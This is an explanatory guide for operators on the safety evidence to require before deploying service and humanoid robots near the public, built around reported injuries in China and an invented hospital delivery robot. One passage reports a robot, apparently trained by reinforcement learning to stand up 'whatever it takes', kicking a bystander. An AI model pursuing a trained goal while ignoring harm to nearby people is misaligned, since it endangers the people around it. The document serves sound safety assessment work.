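# Safety evidence operators should require before deploying robots near people

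## Why a demonstration is not enough, and what a robot near people consists of

A growing number of robots work around the public. They carry meals and linen through hospitals, move stock in shops and warehouses, greet visitors in public buildings and perform for crowds. Industrial robots have mostly worked behind fences, with trained staff around them, but a robot in a corridor meets patients, children and people looking at their phones. Much of its behaviour may also come from a learned model, which is software trained on examples rather than written rule by rule, so nobody can tell what the robot will do by reading the code. The operator, the organisation that deploys the robot and answers for the site, must still judge whether it is safe enough for the people around it. However, the developer, the company that makes the robot or its control software, has most of the evidence.

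Operators often see a demonstration first, and in China demonstrations have become a business. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), published in 中国新闻周刊, cites the research firm iiMedia, which estimated the country's robot rental market at about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and expected it to pass 10 billion in 2026. An amusement park manager told the magazine that anyone who can afford a robot can enter the business, and that without a common standard the people running the robots do not know what would count as compliance. Three injuries that the press reported in 2026 happened at displays or rehearsals of this kind.

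### Three injuries and the missing records

On 12 November 2025, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree injured a five-year-old girl who had come with her kindergarten to see it at the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. The robot walked two steps forward, raised a leg and spun, and its foot hit her in the mouth. She lost four milk teeth and needed three stitches. The fullest account, 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), came out nine months later. A museum official told its reporters that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly during a rehearsal that was not part of the scheduled visit. The girl's mother, who had gone through the surveillance video, said there was no barrier, warning line or attendant. The family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, the robot's logs and an investigation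 report, but had received none of them when the story ran. Days later the parties settled on undisclosed terms, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026).

"Operator error" is an incomplete explanation. Even if the man pressed the wrong button, whether the robot should have accepted a kick command with a child within reach of its leg is a question about its design. Three records would have helped to answer it: the timestamped command log, the clear distance the developer prescribes for that move, if any, and the results of a test in which someone commands the kick with a child-sized dummy standing too close. It is also unknown whether the robot had any working function for detecting people, and whether anyone had altered its software after the purchase. According to 中国新闻周刊, museums often have Unitree robots developed further for shows. When reporters asked the museum's contractor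 whether it had done so, the company replied only that it provides operating services.

The second injury happened in Shaanxi province on 21 March 2026. A humanoid was doing twirls and kicks inside a cordoned-off area when its arm swung into the face of a boy standing nearby. NDTV and Asianet Newsable both reported that handlers rushed in to pull the robot away and that it carried on with its routine. Both outlets tentatively identified it as Unitree's 35 kg G1, and neither gave a cause.

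Because this show had a cordon, the most useful evidence would have been three distances: how far the arm reaches at full stretch, how far the robot drifts over a whole routine, and how far beyond that the tape stood. Operators should also ask for a contact test. The dance went on, which suggests that a blow to the arm triggered no stop, but the video cannot show whether a stop function failed, had been switched off, or never existed. A case from the same month makes the last explanation plausible. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026) describes a mall show in Linyi, Shandong province, where a boy crossed the safety line and a robot's leg hit him during a martial arts sequence. The rental company said the robot could not break off a movement in time once it had received the instruction.

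Accounts of the third injury conflict. On 3 February 2026, a humanoid performing in a Chengdu shopping mall collided with an elderly spectator. Witnesses in Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* said that the spectator ran into the approaching robot while trying to get out of its way, and that both fell. The magazine 中国新闻周刊 reported that the robot, about 1.6 m tall, suddenly left its preset path, moved towards the crowd and knocked the spectator down, causing soft-tissue bruising. It added that there was no physical barrier. The manufacturer's name did not become public.

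A log of the robot's planned and measured positions would help determine whether, in this case, the robot lost track of where it was, followed a bad command, or followed a path that someone had drawn too close to the front row. An operator would also want to know what the robot does when a person steps in front of it at short range, and how it falls, since a falling humanoid can hurt people whatever the cause.

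All three events also appear in the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, where a language model writes the summaries. *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* places the event in a shopping mall and attributes it to a failure to detect the child, but the two news reports support neither detail. *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* recasts the Chengdu collision as a malfunction. *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* attributes a kick to "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", but according to the museum, a man with a controller triggered it. An operator who looks up a developer's incident history in such a database should read the original reports before drawing conclusions.

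Video of a robot near people does not establish why an injury did or did not happen. 方 (2026), in *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？*, lists four explanations that footage of an injury leaves open: the robot did not detect the person, it received a wrong command, the surroundings fell outside its conditions of use (the places, people, speeds and loads for which the developer says it is safe), or somebody misused it. Similarly, a robot filmed passing a nurse safely may have detected her, or its path may have happened to miss her. When Xpeng's humanoid Iron fell over at its first public demonstration, in Shenzhen in January 2026, the company answered that Iron had walked normally multiple times and fallen only once. One fall in a handful of walks is an alarming rate for a robot meant to work among frail people.

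*Built for the Real World*, a page by Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid Digit, concludes from demonstrations in which robots bump into people that the robots' makers have not prioritised safety. Agility sells a competing product, and its conclusion is too hasty, because a venue can make a well-designed robot unsafe by removing a barrier or ignoring a limit. But Agility says it began its own work by asking what a robot is safe for, where, and for whom, and those are the right questions to ask about any demonstration.

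### From sensors to motors

A robot of this kind runs a loop. Cameras, depth sensors and laser scanners measure the surroundings, while other sensors measure the angles of the joints, the speed of the wheels and the tilt of the body. Software uses these readings to choose a movement. Motor controllers then convert the movement into electric currents, typically hundreds of times a second. The robot moves, and the sensors measure again.

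In older designs, engineers wrote the software between the sensors and the motors as separate programs for building a map, planning a route and avoiding obstacles. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can replace much of this with a single learned model that takes in camera images and a spoken or written instruction ("take this box to ward 4") and outputs movements. This makes the robot more flexible, because nobody has to program each task, but no line of code in the model corresponds to "keep away from people". If the robot does keep away, it does so because of patterns in its training data, and the only way to find out how far those patterns hold is to test it.

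Learned models can also handle lower-level control, such as balance and limb movement. In February 2026 Futurism reported on a video of a G1 that, while getting up after a fall, kicked the man who had tried to hold it upright, bloodying his nose. Eren Chen, who shared the footage and says he works for another robot company, Booster Robotics, blamed reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding results. He wrote that the robot learns to do "whatever it takes" to stand up. This is a competitor's interpretation of a video rather than the finding of an investigation, but the mechanism is plausible. If training rewards standing and never penalises hitting a bystander, the learned behaviour won't account for bystanders.

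This is why developers add a safety layer: sensors, controllers and brakes that work separately from the learned model and can override it. Agility Robotics describes how it developed this layer for its Digit robot. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but found that the robot fell over when communication with the controller failed, which created a new danger. Next they added an onboard safety controller, a small dedicated industrial computer that steps in when the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. They also added a controlled stop, which brings the robot to rest before cutting its power. Even with these safeguards, every Digit the company has deployed works behind physical barriers, and only the coming fifth generation is meant to share a space with people, at a distance.

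So operators need to know more than that a robot has an independent safety layer. The layer acts only on what its own sensors cover. It can stop a movement, but it cannot detect that the robot is delivering the wrong patient's medicine. It may also be less independent than it sounds. Agility plans to run human detection for safety on an NVIDIA computing platform, presumably with learned models. If so, the layer itself needs the kind of testing that it was supposed to make less critical. People also switch protections off, or leave them off. Zhou Di, an engineer whom 胡 interviewed, said that crowds easily block a robot's sensors and that many shows skip the available limits on force and range of movement for effect. At a Shenzhen trade fair in 2016, as 方 recounts, a worker pressed forward instead of back and drove a robot into a glass panel, and the fragments cut a visitor's ankle. The robot's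 visor was open, which on that model switched off the obstacle sensors.

A test of that robot with its visor closed would have been accurate but would not have helped the visitor. Operators need evidence about the deployed configuration, which is the exact combination of model weights, software, sensors, hardware and settings that will run on site. Experience with a similar machine is a poor substitute. The Xiangyang museum had invited the public to dance with robots two months before the injury, but a museum official told 紫牛新闻 that those robots were rented and the one that kicked the girl was a later purchase.

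### An example: a delivery robot in a hospital

In an invented example, a hospital wants a robot to carry medicines, samples and linen between wards. The robot weighs 120 kg, runs on wheels and has one arm for opening doors and handing over boxes. A VLA controls the wheels and the arm. The robot travels at up to 1.0 m/s, a slow walking pace, in corridors that patients and visitors use. A separate safety laser scanner sweeps a horizontal plane a little above the floor. If it detects anything in a zone in front of the robot, it triggers the brakes, regardless of the VLA's output.

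At full speed the robot has ½ × 120 × 1.0² = 60 joules of kinetic energy, while a 35 kg humanoid walking at the same speed has 17.5 joules. Halving the hospital robot's speed would cut its energy to a quarter, or 15 joules. At full speed, it travels 10 cm for every tenth of a second between a person stepping out of a doorway and the brakes taking hold. Because the scanner covers only a flat plane, it will detect shins, bed wheels and the feet of a walking frame, but not the face of someone leaning out of a wheelchair at the height of the robot's arm.

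A hazard is a potential source of harm. This robot's hazards include the moving base, the arm, the battery and any box it might drop. Risk combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be, so the same hazard carries a different risk at three in the morning than at visiting time. Residual risk is what remains after all the protective measures are in place. Suppose that without the scanner the robot would injure someone once in 2,000 hours of driving, and that the scanner prevents 99% of those injuries. The residual risk is then one injury in 200,000 hours. For a robot that drives 12 hours a day, the scanner reduces injuries from one every five or six months to one in about 46 years. Ten such robots would injure someone about once in just under five years, and the hospital has to decide whether that is acceptable. The estimate also depends on the 99% figure, which may have been measured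 in conditions unlike the hospital's, such as a hall with no beds.

A safety function is one whose failure can immediately increase risk. Stopping for a person and holding the speed below 1.0 m/s are both safety functions. Understanding the words "ward 4" is not, at least as far as collisions go, because a failure there sends the linen to the wrong place. When a safety function acts, or when the robot detects a fault, the robot should enter a safe state, which for the hospital robot means wheels braked and arm still. The safe state needs to be chosen carefully, because a robot that stops across a fire door or in the path of a resuscitation team creates a new hazard, and a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone nearby. Kneeling may be a safer state for a two-legged robot.

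### Who knows what

Often a third company, the integrator, fits the developer's robot to the operator's site and task. In the hospital, the developer knows how it trained the VLA, which tests the robot failed, and how the safety layer works. The integrator knows the settings: the map, the size of the scanner's stop zone, and the speed limit at each corner. The hospital knows that dialysis patients cross the main corridor at noon and that night staff prop the doors open. These facts can combine to create a danger that none of the three knows enough to see.

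The Xiangyang accident shows how unclear the division of roles can be. Unitree made the robot, and the museum had bought it. A contractor, Anda Chuangzhan, ran the building and employed the robot's operator. A museum official told 紫牛新闻 that the museum's contract made the contractor the first party responsible for safety on site. The contractor referred reporters to the museum for the cause of the accident. No one has said publicly whose job it was to decide how close to children the robot could perform a spinning kick.

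The operator cannot produce most of the missing evidence itself. It has no access to the training data, no laboratory, and no acceptable way to test near-collisions on its own patients. Zheng Fei, a law professor whom 方 quotes, notes that companies hold the core technical data and operating logs, which makes it hard for injured people to prove cause and fault. An operator knows little more than they do, but it has leverage before the purchase, because the developer wants the sale.

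In China, at least, an operator can be liable for an accident even if it did not know the robot's risks. In 2024 a delivery robot in a restaurant in Chaozhou, Guangdong province, knocked down a running child under four. The restaurant argued that its staff had repeatedly told the mother to watch the child. The court found that the restaurant had not proved it met its duty to keep the premises safe, found the guardian also at fault, and made the restaurant bear half the loss. The robot's brand is liable only if evidence shows a defect, according to a lawyer whom 胡 interviewed, and the brand holds most of that evidence. An operator also can't treat an insurer's willingness to cover the robot as a sign that someone has checked it. The same lawyer said that insurers have almost no claims history to work from, and that manufacturers may not share their data with them either.

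Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, with less on cybersecurity and standards. For evidence about a particular robot, the operator has to rely on what the developer and integrator provide, and some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others. A demonstration shows that a robot can do something at least once, under conditions the presenter chooses. A certificate is a certification body's statement that a named version of a product met a named standard. A test report records what a tester did to a particular robot, how many times, and with what results. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

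The hospital could easily receive a video and a certificate and think it had enough evidence. But the video might show an empty corridor, and the certificate might cover only the laser scanner. Even if both are genuine, they don't show what the arm does when a visitor leans over it.

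## Describing the site, the people and the pass criteria before asking for evidence

The hospital is less likely to make this mistake if, before reading anything the developer sends, it writes down what it needs to know. Once it has recorded that visitors lean over the robot at the ward desk, it will notice that neither the video nor the certificate covers them.

A developer tests for the site it has in mind. Test methods for service robots from the international standards body ISO (2020) let the manufacturer choose the tests and their settings from its own risk assessment, and a manufacturer that pictures an office probably won't test with a walking frame. The operator can correct this by describing its own site, where it usually has a legal duty to assess the risks anyway. ISO's *Robotics — Application services provided by service robots — Safety management systems requirements* (ISO 31101,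 2023) sets out how organisations that run service robots can do such an assessment, and its examples include carrying goods to patients in hospital. The standard counts trials as service, so even a two-week pilot needs a description of the site.

### Where the robot and people meet

The description starts with a floor plan. Someone from the hospital walks the robot's route at several times of day, including the night shift, and marks every place where the robot will cross a person's path, wait beside someone or hand something over. Doors and lifts deserve particular attention, because a robot that can't operate them needs a person beside it at every door. *Laser-Based People Detection and Obstacle Avoidance for a Hospital Transport Robot* describes a robot, tested in a 2,000-bed Chinese hospital, that could operate neither.

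*Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas* (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) lists features that make public places hard for robots, such as glass walls, slopes, narrow passages and streams of people moving in opposite directions. It describes crowds by size, density and movement, and a site description needs that level of detail too. The hospital could record that the main corridor is 2.4 m wide but only 1.6 m where beds stand along the wall, and that there are two people in it at 3 a.m. and forty at visiting time.

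Ordinary features of a site can confuse a robot's sensors. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked hard, and up to nine passengers were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Pepe Aaviksoo, head of operations at the robot's operator, Starship Technologies, said bright billboards and traffic lights had disoriented it, and that special situations will always arise. 科技小蘑菇 (2026), in *闯红灯撞公交还肇事逃逸*, adds that many people consider billboards and traffic lights the most ordinary sights at a city junction. The injured passengers were inside the bus and never touched the robot. The hospital's description should therefore include people the robot can hurt indirectly, such as a patient on a trolley whose porter has to stop suddenly.

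The description also needs to list who is there, because contact that barely hurts one person can seriously injure another. In an example from Salvini and colleagues, a machine rolls onto a frail elderly person's foot and causes a serious injury, though most of the harm might have been prevented if the person had been wearing ski boots. The hospital's list would include children, patients with walking frames or drips, wheelchair users, people who are confused, deaf or partially sighted, and visitors who have never seen the robot before.

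Developers sometimes restrict who may use a robot by age, height, skill or medical condition, which ISO 31101 calls a "user limit". A user here is someone who benefits from the service, so a minimum user age of 14 doesn't protect a younger child who is only walking past the robot. Most people in a hospital corridor are bystanders like this.

The description should also give numbers for tasks and surroundings. The invented robot carries up to 30 kg, and its arm can hold boxes of up to 5 kg. Its speed limit is 1.0 m/s, half the speed of the delivery robot in *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, which travels at 2.0 m/s. The hospital should also record the damp vinyl after cleaning, the ramp to the old wing, the dimmed lights at night, the low sun through the glass entrance, and rain or ice if the robot crosses a yard. *From Safety Standards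 to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) extends the risk assessment to the robot's complete life cycle, which is sensible because charging, cleaning and freeing a stuck robot can bring people closer to it than a delivery does.

### Misuse and interference

People will do things that the instructions forbid. In June 2026 a two-year-old girl in Wuhan crouched down to play with a robot dog outside a robot shop, and it hit her in the forehead. 方 cites her family as saying that another child was controlling it. Both the crouching toddler and the child at the controls were foreseeable, but a developer may not have considered either. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* criticises the 2014 safety standard for personal care robots for assuming that public places have the same hazards as homes and offices, an assumption that leaves out crowds, social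 norms and misbehaviour.

Some misuse is easy to test. Before the Chinese transport robot went to the hospital, its researchers had a person walk slowly in front of it and deliberately refuse to give way. The robot moved forward a little, stopped, and moved forward again. This is probably harmless with a healthy researcher, but a hospital would want to know how close the robot comes to a patient who can't step aside.

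The hospital lists who might deliberately interfere with the robot and what access they have. A bored teenager can shout instructions, hold up a sign or cover a sensor. A thief who wants the medicines may have watched the robot for a week. A dismissed employee may still know a password. With this list, the hospital can ask for tests against what these people might do, instead of a general assurance that the robot is secure.

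### From a hazard to a pass criterion

A hazard described as "something goes wrong at the handover" is too broad to test. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) looked for more specific hazards with MammoBot, a two-armed robot under development to support patients during breast X-rays. They drew the procedure as a series of steps and considered five ways each could fail: it does not happen, happens without a reason, happens too early, happens too late, or happens with a wrong value, such as too much force. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing or from people misreading the robot's state rather than from broken parts. They also listed patients' errors separately from radiographers', because the two groups need different safeguards.

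The same five questions apply when the hospital robot hands a box to a nurse. The gripper might never release the box, open with nobody there, let go before the nurse has hold of it, or keep hold while she pulls. The robot might also offer the wrong box. The hospital then turns each failure into a claim, a statement that a test could disprove, and gives each claim a pass criterion.

A useful pass criterion sets a number based on the hazard. "The robot detects people reliably" is a poor criterion because almost any test result is compatible with it. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) sets such a number for a farm robot that treats plants with ultraviolet light. The robot fails if it detects a person only when they are less than 3.6 m away, because it then turns off the light too late.

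For the hospital robot, suppose that the brakes take hold 0.3 seconds after detection and slow the robot by 1 m/s every second. From 1.0 m/s, it travels 0.3 m before braking and 0.5 m while braking, and comes to rest after 1.3 seconds. In that time, a visitor walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 1.8 m. The robot therefore has to detect the visitor at least 2.6 m away, and the hospital might ask for 3 m. The criterion could read:

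*At 1.0 m/s, carrying 30 kg on damp vinyl, in light from 50 to 1,000 lux, the robot detects an adult walking towards it at 1.4 m/s, a standing six-year-old, a person with a walking frame and a person lying on the floor, each at 3 m or more. It starts braking within 0.3 seconds and stops without contact.*

This criterion specifies the person, posture, distance, light and response time, so the developer can't meet it with a video of an empty corridor. It includes a person on the floor because people fall, and a robot may respond badly when they do. 科技小蘑菇 reports that a 73-year-old woman in Arizona is suing Starship, alleging that one of its robots knocked her down and hit her repeatedly as she tried to get up.

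This criterion does not cover a child running towards the robot at 3 m/s, for whom the robot needs 4.7 m. A draft revision of the service-robot standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), tells readers in a footnote to consider whether the usual data on approach speeds suit elderly people and children. Slowing the robot down may be easier than fitting better sensors. At 0.5 m/s, the distance it needs for the walking visitor falls from 2.6 m to 1.4 m. If someone steps out of a doorway half a metre ahead, no sensor can detect them at 3 m, so the hospital needs either a much lower speed there (at 0.3 m/s the robot stops within 14 cm) or evidence about what a collision would do.

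The hospital should date its criteria and send them out before it sees any results. Otherwise, a report showing detection at 2 m in good light will make that performance look sufficient. If a criterion later proves unreasonable, the hospital can change it, but it should record why.

The robot should also have to pass in each listed condition separately, because averages can hide failures. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave language models written descriptions of a fire and had them choose a direction. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, since superseded, chose correctly in all 100 runs of an easy version of the task, but in only 67 of 100 when the description also mentioned important documents elsewhere in the building. Averaging the two results gives 83.5%, which hides how often the model failed in the second version. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was right every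 time in both versions of the task, so a developer's results for one model version may not hold for the next.

Large totals are hard to interpret for the same reason. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, cites the American company Diligent Robotics, which reports more than 1.25 million hospital deliveries by its robot Moxi. The total doesn't show how many of those deliveries took Moxi through a crowd or past people who could not get out of its way.

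### How much evidence each hazard needs

The hospital should expect more evidence for hazards that could cause severe harm or that people are often exposed to, and less for hazards people can easily avoid. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) rates a collision between an orchard vehicle and a person as serious, and exposure as frequent, both in the developers' own tests and in commercial use. The developers judged that people could avoid the vehicle under specific conditions in the tests, but that avoidance was scarcely possible in commercial use, where they expected curious people to approach. Under ISO 13849-1, the machinery standard they used for the ratings, that change alone tightens the requirement for a safety function from less than one dangerous failure in a million hours to less than one in ten million.

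A scoring method from the safety company Pilz makes it easier to compare sites. *Safety evaluation of robot applications*, by Švarný, Rustler and Hoffmann, explains that the assessor multiplies four numbers: the degree of harm, how often the situation arises, how likely harm then is, and how hard it is to avoid. Suppose the 120 kg robot could knock someone down and break their leg, which scores 5 for harm, and that this is "unlikely" at all three sites below, which scores 1.25 for likelihood.

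| | Fenced warehouse aisle | Staffed shared floor | Public lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who meets the moving robot | Trained maintenance staff, monthly (1) | Trained workers, hourly (4) | Anyone, constantly (5) |
| Can they avoid it? | Yes (0.75) | Yes (0.75) | Only in some circumstances (2.5) |
| Score | 4.7, negligible | 18.8, low | 78.1, significant |
| Evidence to ask for | Proof that opening the gate stops the robot | Stopping tests with adults in working postures; staff training records | Stopping and contact tests with children, frail people and people on the floor; tests in crowds; misuse and attack tests |

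The scores help to rank hazards, but a score of 78.1 does not mean nearly seventeen times the danger of 4.7, because every factor is a judgement. The method also assumes that only trained people work with the robot and that a second person is there to stop it, but neither assumption holds in a lobby. Evidence from the aisle may not apply to the lobby at all, because the ISO (2025) standard for industrial robots excludes service robots in places open to the public.

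Severity may be the hardest factor to rate. Salvini and colleagues cite research on robot arms suggesting that injuries are unavoidable above 16 kg unless the robot almost stops near people. They also cite collision tests with child dummies, in which machines weighing 80 to 200 kg and moving at 0.55 and 1.66 m/s had a low probability of causing even minor injuries. The hospital robot's weight and speed are within the tested ranges, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the dummies represented children aged six and ten, and an 85-year-old who is knocked down may break a hip. Because the evidence conflicts, the hospital should assume the higher severity and let the developer argue for a lower one.

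### The hospital's table

The hospital can now put its hazards into one table, with a last column that compares the site with the developer's conditions of use. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that standards for automated driving distinguish the "target operational domain", where the vehicle will operate, from the "operational design domain", where it is capable of operating. All the entries below are invented. How many trials each test needs is a separate, statistical question.

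| Hazard | Claim | Pass criterion | Type of evidence | Conditions of use, and gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a walking person | The robot stops before it touches anyone walking towards it | The criterion above: detection at 3 m, braking within 0.3 s, no contact | Stopping tests with moving dummies | Adults, 300 lux or more. Gap: children; night lighting of 50 lux |
| Trapping against a wall | The robot cannot hold a person against a wall or bed | It waits if a person has less than 0.8 m of free width; after contact it stops pushing, and one nurse can roll it away within 10 s | Contact-force measurements; timed release test | Corridors at least 2.0 m wide. Gap: 1.6 m beside the beds |
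| Dropped load | The arm does not drop a box on anyone | It holds a 5 kg box through an emergency stop and releases it only when someone has hold of it | Handover and stopping tests with the heaviest and smoothest boxes | Boxes up to 5 kg. No gap |
| Wrong object handed over | Medicines reach only the ward on their label | The box stays locked unless label, ward and staff badge match, even with similar ward names and misheard instructions | Tests of the deployed model with confusing labels and speech; separate test of the lock | Not mentioned. Gap |
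| Blocked exit | The robot does not obstruct a fire door or resuscitation route | It leaves a marked zone within 20 s of stopping, or one person can release the brakes and roll it clear within 30 s | Tests with simulated faults at the real doors; timed trial with night staff | Robot waits for remote help. Gap: no time limit |
| Deliberate interference | A visitor cannot make the robot drive at people or open the box | Speed limit, stop function and lock all hold against every attempt on the agreed list | Adversarial input tests; sensor spoofing tests | Trained staff supervise. Gap: nobody does at night |

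A gap means that evidence is missing, not that the robot failed a test. In the collision row, the robot may have passed every stopping test the developer ran, but none took place in a corridor at 50 lux. The hospital can ask for new tests at that light level, keep the route brightly lit, or run the robot only by day. The last two would close the gap for lighting but not for children, who come at visiting time.

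The conditions of use do not mention medicines, and the hospital and the developer could interpret that omission differently. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), OpenODD, a format for describing where automated vehicles can operate, has a restrictive mode that excludes anything unlisted and a permissive mode that includes it. The hospital should tell the developer at the outset that it will read the conditions restrictively. A better safety layer for collisions would not fill this gap. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that a physical safety filter cannot infer that handing over a knife is dangerous in a particular context.

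Some of the criteria conflict. A robot that brakes for everyone within 3 m will stand still for much of visiting time, possibly in front of a fire door. The hospital should therefore require the developer to run the collision and exit tests with the same settings. Otherwise the robot could pass the collision test with a long stop zone and the exit test with a short one.

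## Which documents to ask for, and what the law does and does not give the operator

The hospital can now send its table to the developer and ask for documents that bear on each row: the instructions for use, the risk assessment, the test reports, the certificates, a software inventory and, if one exists, the safety case. Some of these come with the robot, but the hospital can get others only if the developer agrees, even where the law requires the developer to write them. The main law requiring such documents is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. In the regulation, "manufacturer" means the company responsible for a machine's design, which for the hospital robot is the developer.

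### What to look for in each document

Instructions for use are the easiest document to obtain, and the hospital should ask for them before any negotiation. Under the Machinery Regulation, they must cover the intended use, the residual risks, the protective measures the user must take, and misuse that experience has shown might occur. For a robot that drives itself, they must also specify the characteristics of the areas where it is meant to travel and work. The hospital should check whether it can do what the instructions require. Suppose they list contact with the arm as a residual risk and require the user to keep bystanders 1 m away. In the 1.6 m passage beside the beds, a robot 0.6 m wide leaves only 1 m of free space, so nobody could pass it at that distance, and the hospital would be left with a risk that the required measure cannot control there.

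The European Union's regulation also forbids sales literature from contradicting the instructions on health and safety. If the brochure shows children around the robot and the instructions exclude them, the hospital should ask which is right. A robot on a trade-fair stand is even weaker evidence, because exhibitors may show a machine that does not comply with the regulation as long as a visible sign makes this clear.

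A risk assessment lists the hazards, rates each one and records what the developer did about it. The hospital should compare it with its own table and look first for missing hazards, since the developer is unlikely to have tested for something it never listed. It should then check that the developer's measures follow the order set by the regulation, which is to remove or minimise the hazard through design, then add protective devices, and warn users only about the risks that remain. A developer that uses a warning label when it could have fitted a padded arm or a lower speed limit has not followed that order, and the label is little use to a confused patient.

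A test report should identify the robot down to its software version and settings, and give the method, the conditions, the number of trials, every result, and who ran the tests. A list of tests marked "passed" is only a summary. The hospital should also ask for the failures and what the developer changed after each. If a robot passed on the third attempt, the developer may have repeated only the failed test, even though the fix could have affected the others.

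The hospital needs to know which product and version a certificate names, which standard it cites and from what year, who issued it, when it expires, and what conditions apply. The developer affixes the CE mark to machines sold in the EU, and the mark is not a certificate. For any machine outside the categories listed in Annex I of the regulation, the developer also carries out the assessment. Some listed categories require the involvement of a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The body's identification number then follows the CE mark, so the hospital can see on the robot whether an outsider took part.

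The software inventory lets the hospital check whether these documents describe the robot it receives. It should list the version of everything that affects movement: the VLA's weights, the scanner's software, the map, the stop zones and the speed limits. For large files such as model weights, the hospital can ask for a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. If the test report covers version 4.1 and the delivered robot runs 4.3, the hospital needs to know what changed and which tests the developer repeated.

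### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

All of these documents can be accurate and still leave it unclear whether the robot is safe enough for the corridor. A safety case sets out the reasoning that leads from them to that conclusion. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain the structure that many safety cases share. Each claim, like those in the hospital's table, rests on evidence such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that links the two. For the first row of the hospital's table, it might look like this:

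- *Claim:* anywhere on its route, at up to 1.0 m/s, the robot stops before it touches a person walking towards it.
- *Argument:* to stop in time for someone walking at 1.4 m/s, the robot must detect them at least 2.6 m away. It detects people at 3 m, which leaves a margin of 0.4 m.
- *Evidence:* one test report on detection distance and another on braking.

The hospital could accept both test reports and still reject the claim. The 2.6 m figure is based on the robot slowing by 1 m/s every second, and the argument depends on an unstated assumption that the robot will slow at the same rate along the whole route as on the test floor.

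A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case includes the claim that it can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that the wind may be more turbulent higher up. For the hospital robot, a defeater could read "unless it is driving down the ramp to the old wing". If the ramp drops 1 m in every 20 m and the brakes exert the same force as on the flat, gravity cancels about half of their effect, and the robot slows by only 0.5 m/s every second. It then takes 2.3 seconds to stop and travels 1.3 m, while the visitor walks 3.2 m. The robot would therefore have to detect the visitor 4.5 m away. If it detects the visitor at 3 m, the two collide, even though the scanner has performed exactly as the test report describes.

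The developer could answer this defeater with stronger braking and a test on a similar slope, or the hospital could limit the speed on the ramp to 0.5 m/s, which reduces the necessary distance to 2.2 m. The defeater should stay on record in either case. Gohar and colleagues surveyed 46 papers, concluded that developers document defeaters inconsistently, and drew up 16 criteria for doing it better. For the ramp, a good record would include who raised the problem and how they found it; the software version, conditions and component concerned; the severity; the chosen fix and its limits; the remaining risk; and anything that should reopen the question, such as a heavier load. The paper also recommends keeping challenges that the reviewers rejected, which would help a hospital because a developer may have dismissed the ramp problem when its only customer had no ramp.

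Gohar and colleagues tried their format on two case studies and left user studies for later, so there is little evidence yet that it improves reviews. But asking for the defeaters takes the hospital almost no effort. If a safety case for a robot in a busy corridor contains none, probably nobody looked for them.

Learned models make safety cases harder to rely on. Lee and colleagues note that many AI systems depend on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice. If the hospital robot sends spoken instructions to such a model over the internet, the safety case may describe a configuration that no longer exists by the time the hospital reads it. The paper also describes developers who have no agreed measure of correct behaviour and instead argue that the system is no worse than the one it replaces, which nobody certified. A robot developer might write that its machine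 bumps into people no more often than porters with trolleys do. The hospital should ask where the figure for porters comes from, as it may well not have one itself.

The Machinery Regulation does not require a safety case, and a small developer may not have written one. If there isn't one, the hospital can draft the claim and the argument for its two or three worst hazards, using one page per hazard, and ask the developer to supply the evidence and the defeaters.

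### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union requires a technical file, whose contents are listed in Annex IV. The file must include the risk assessment, with the protective measures and, when appropriate, the residual risks (point (b)). It must also include the reports or results of calculations, tests and inspections (point (g)). For autonomous machines whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data, the developer must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and the data, development, testing and validation behind it (point (n)).

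Point (n) comes closest to requiring an account of how the developer trained and tested a learned model. It covers the hospital robot's scanner, because the robot uses scanner data to stop for people. But the developer may argue that the VLA is not safety-related, and so not covered, because the scanner overrides it. However, a visitor's face is above the scanner's plane, and only the VLA keeps the arm away from it. The hospital should ask the developer to state in writing which system keeps the arm away from faces. If it is the VLA, the file should describe how the VLA was trained and validated. If the developer answers that no system does this, the hospital has found a hazard with no safety function and should resolve it before reading further.

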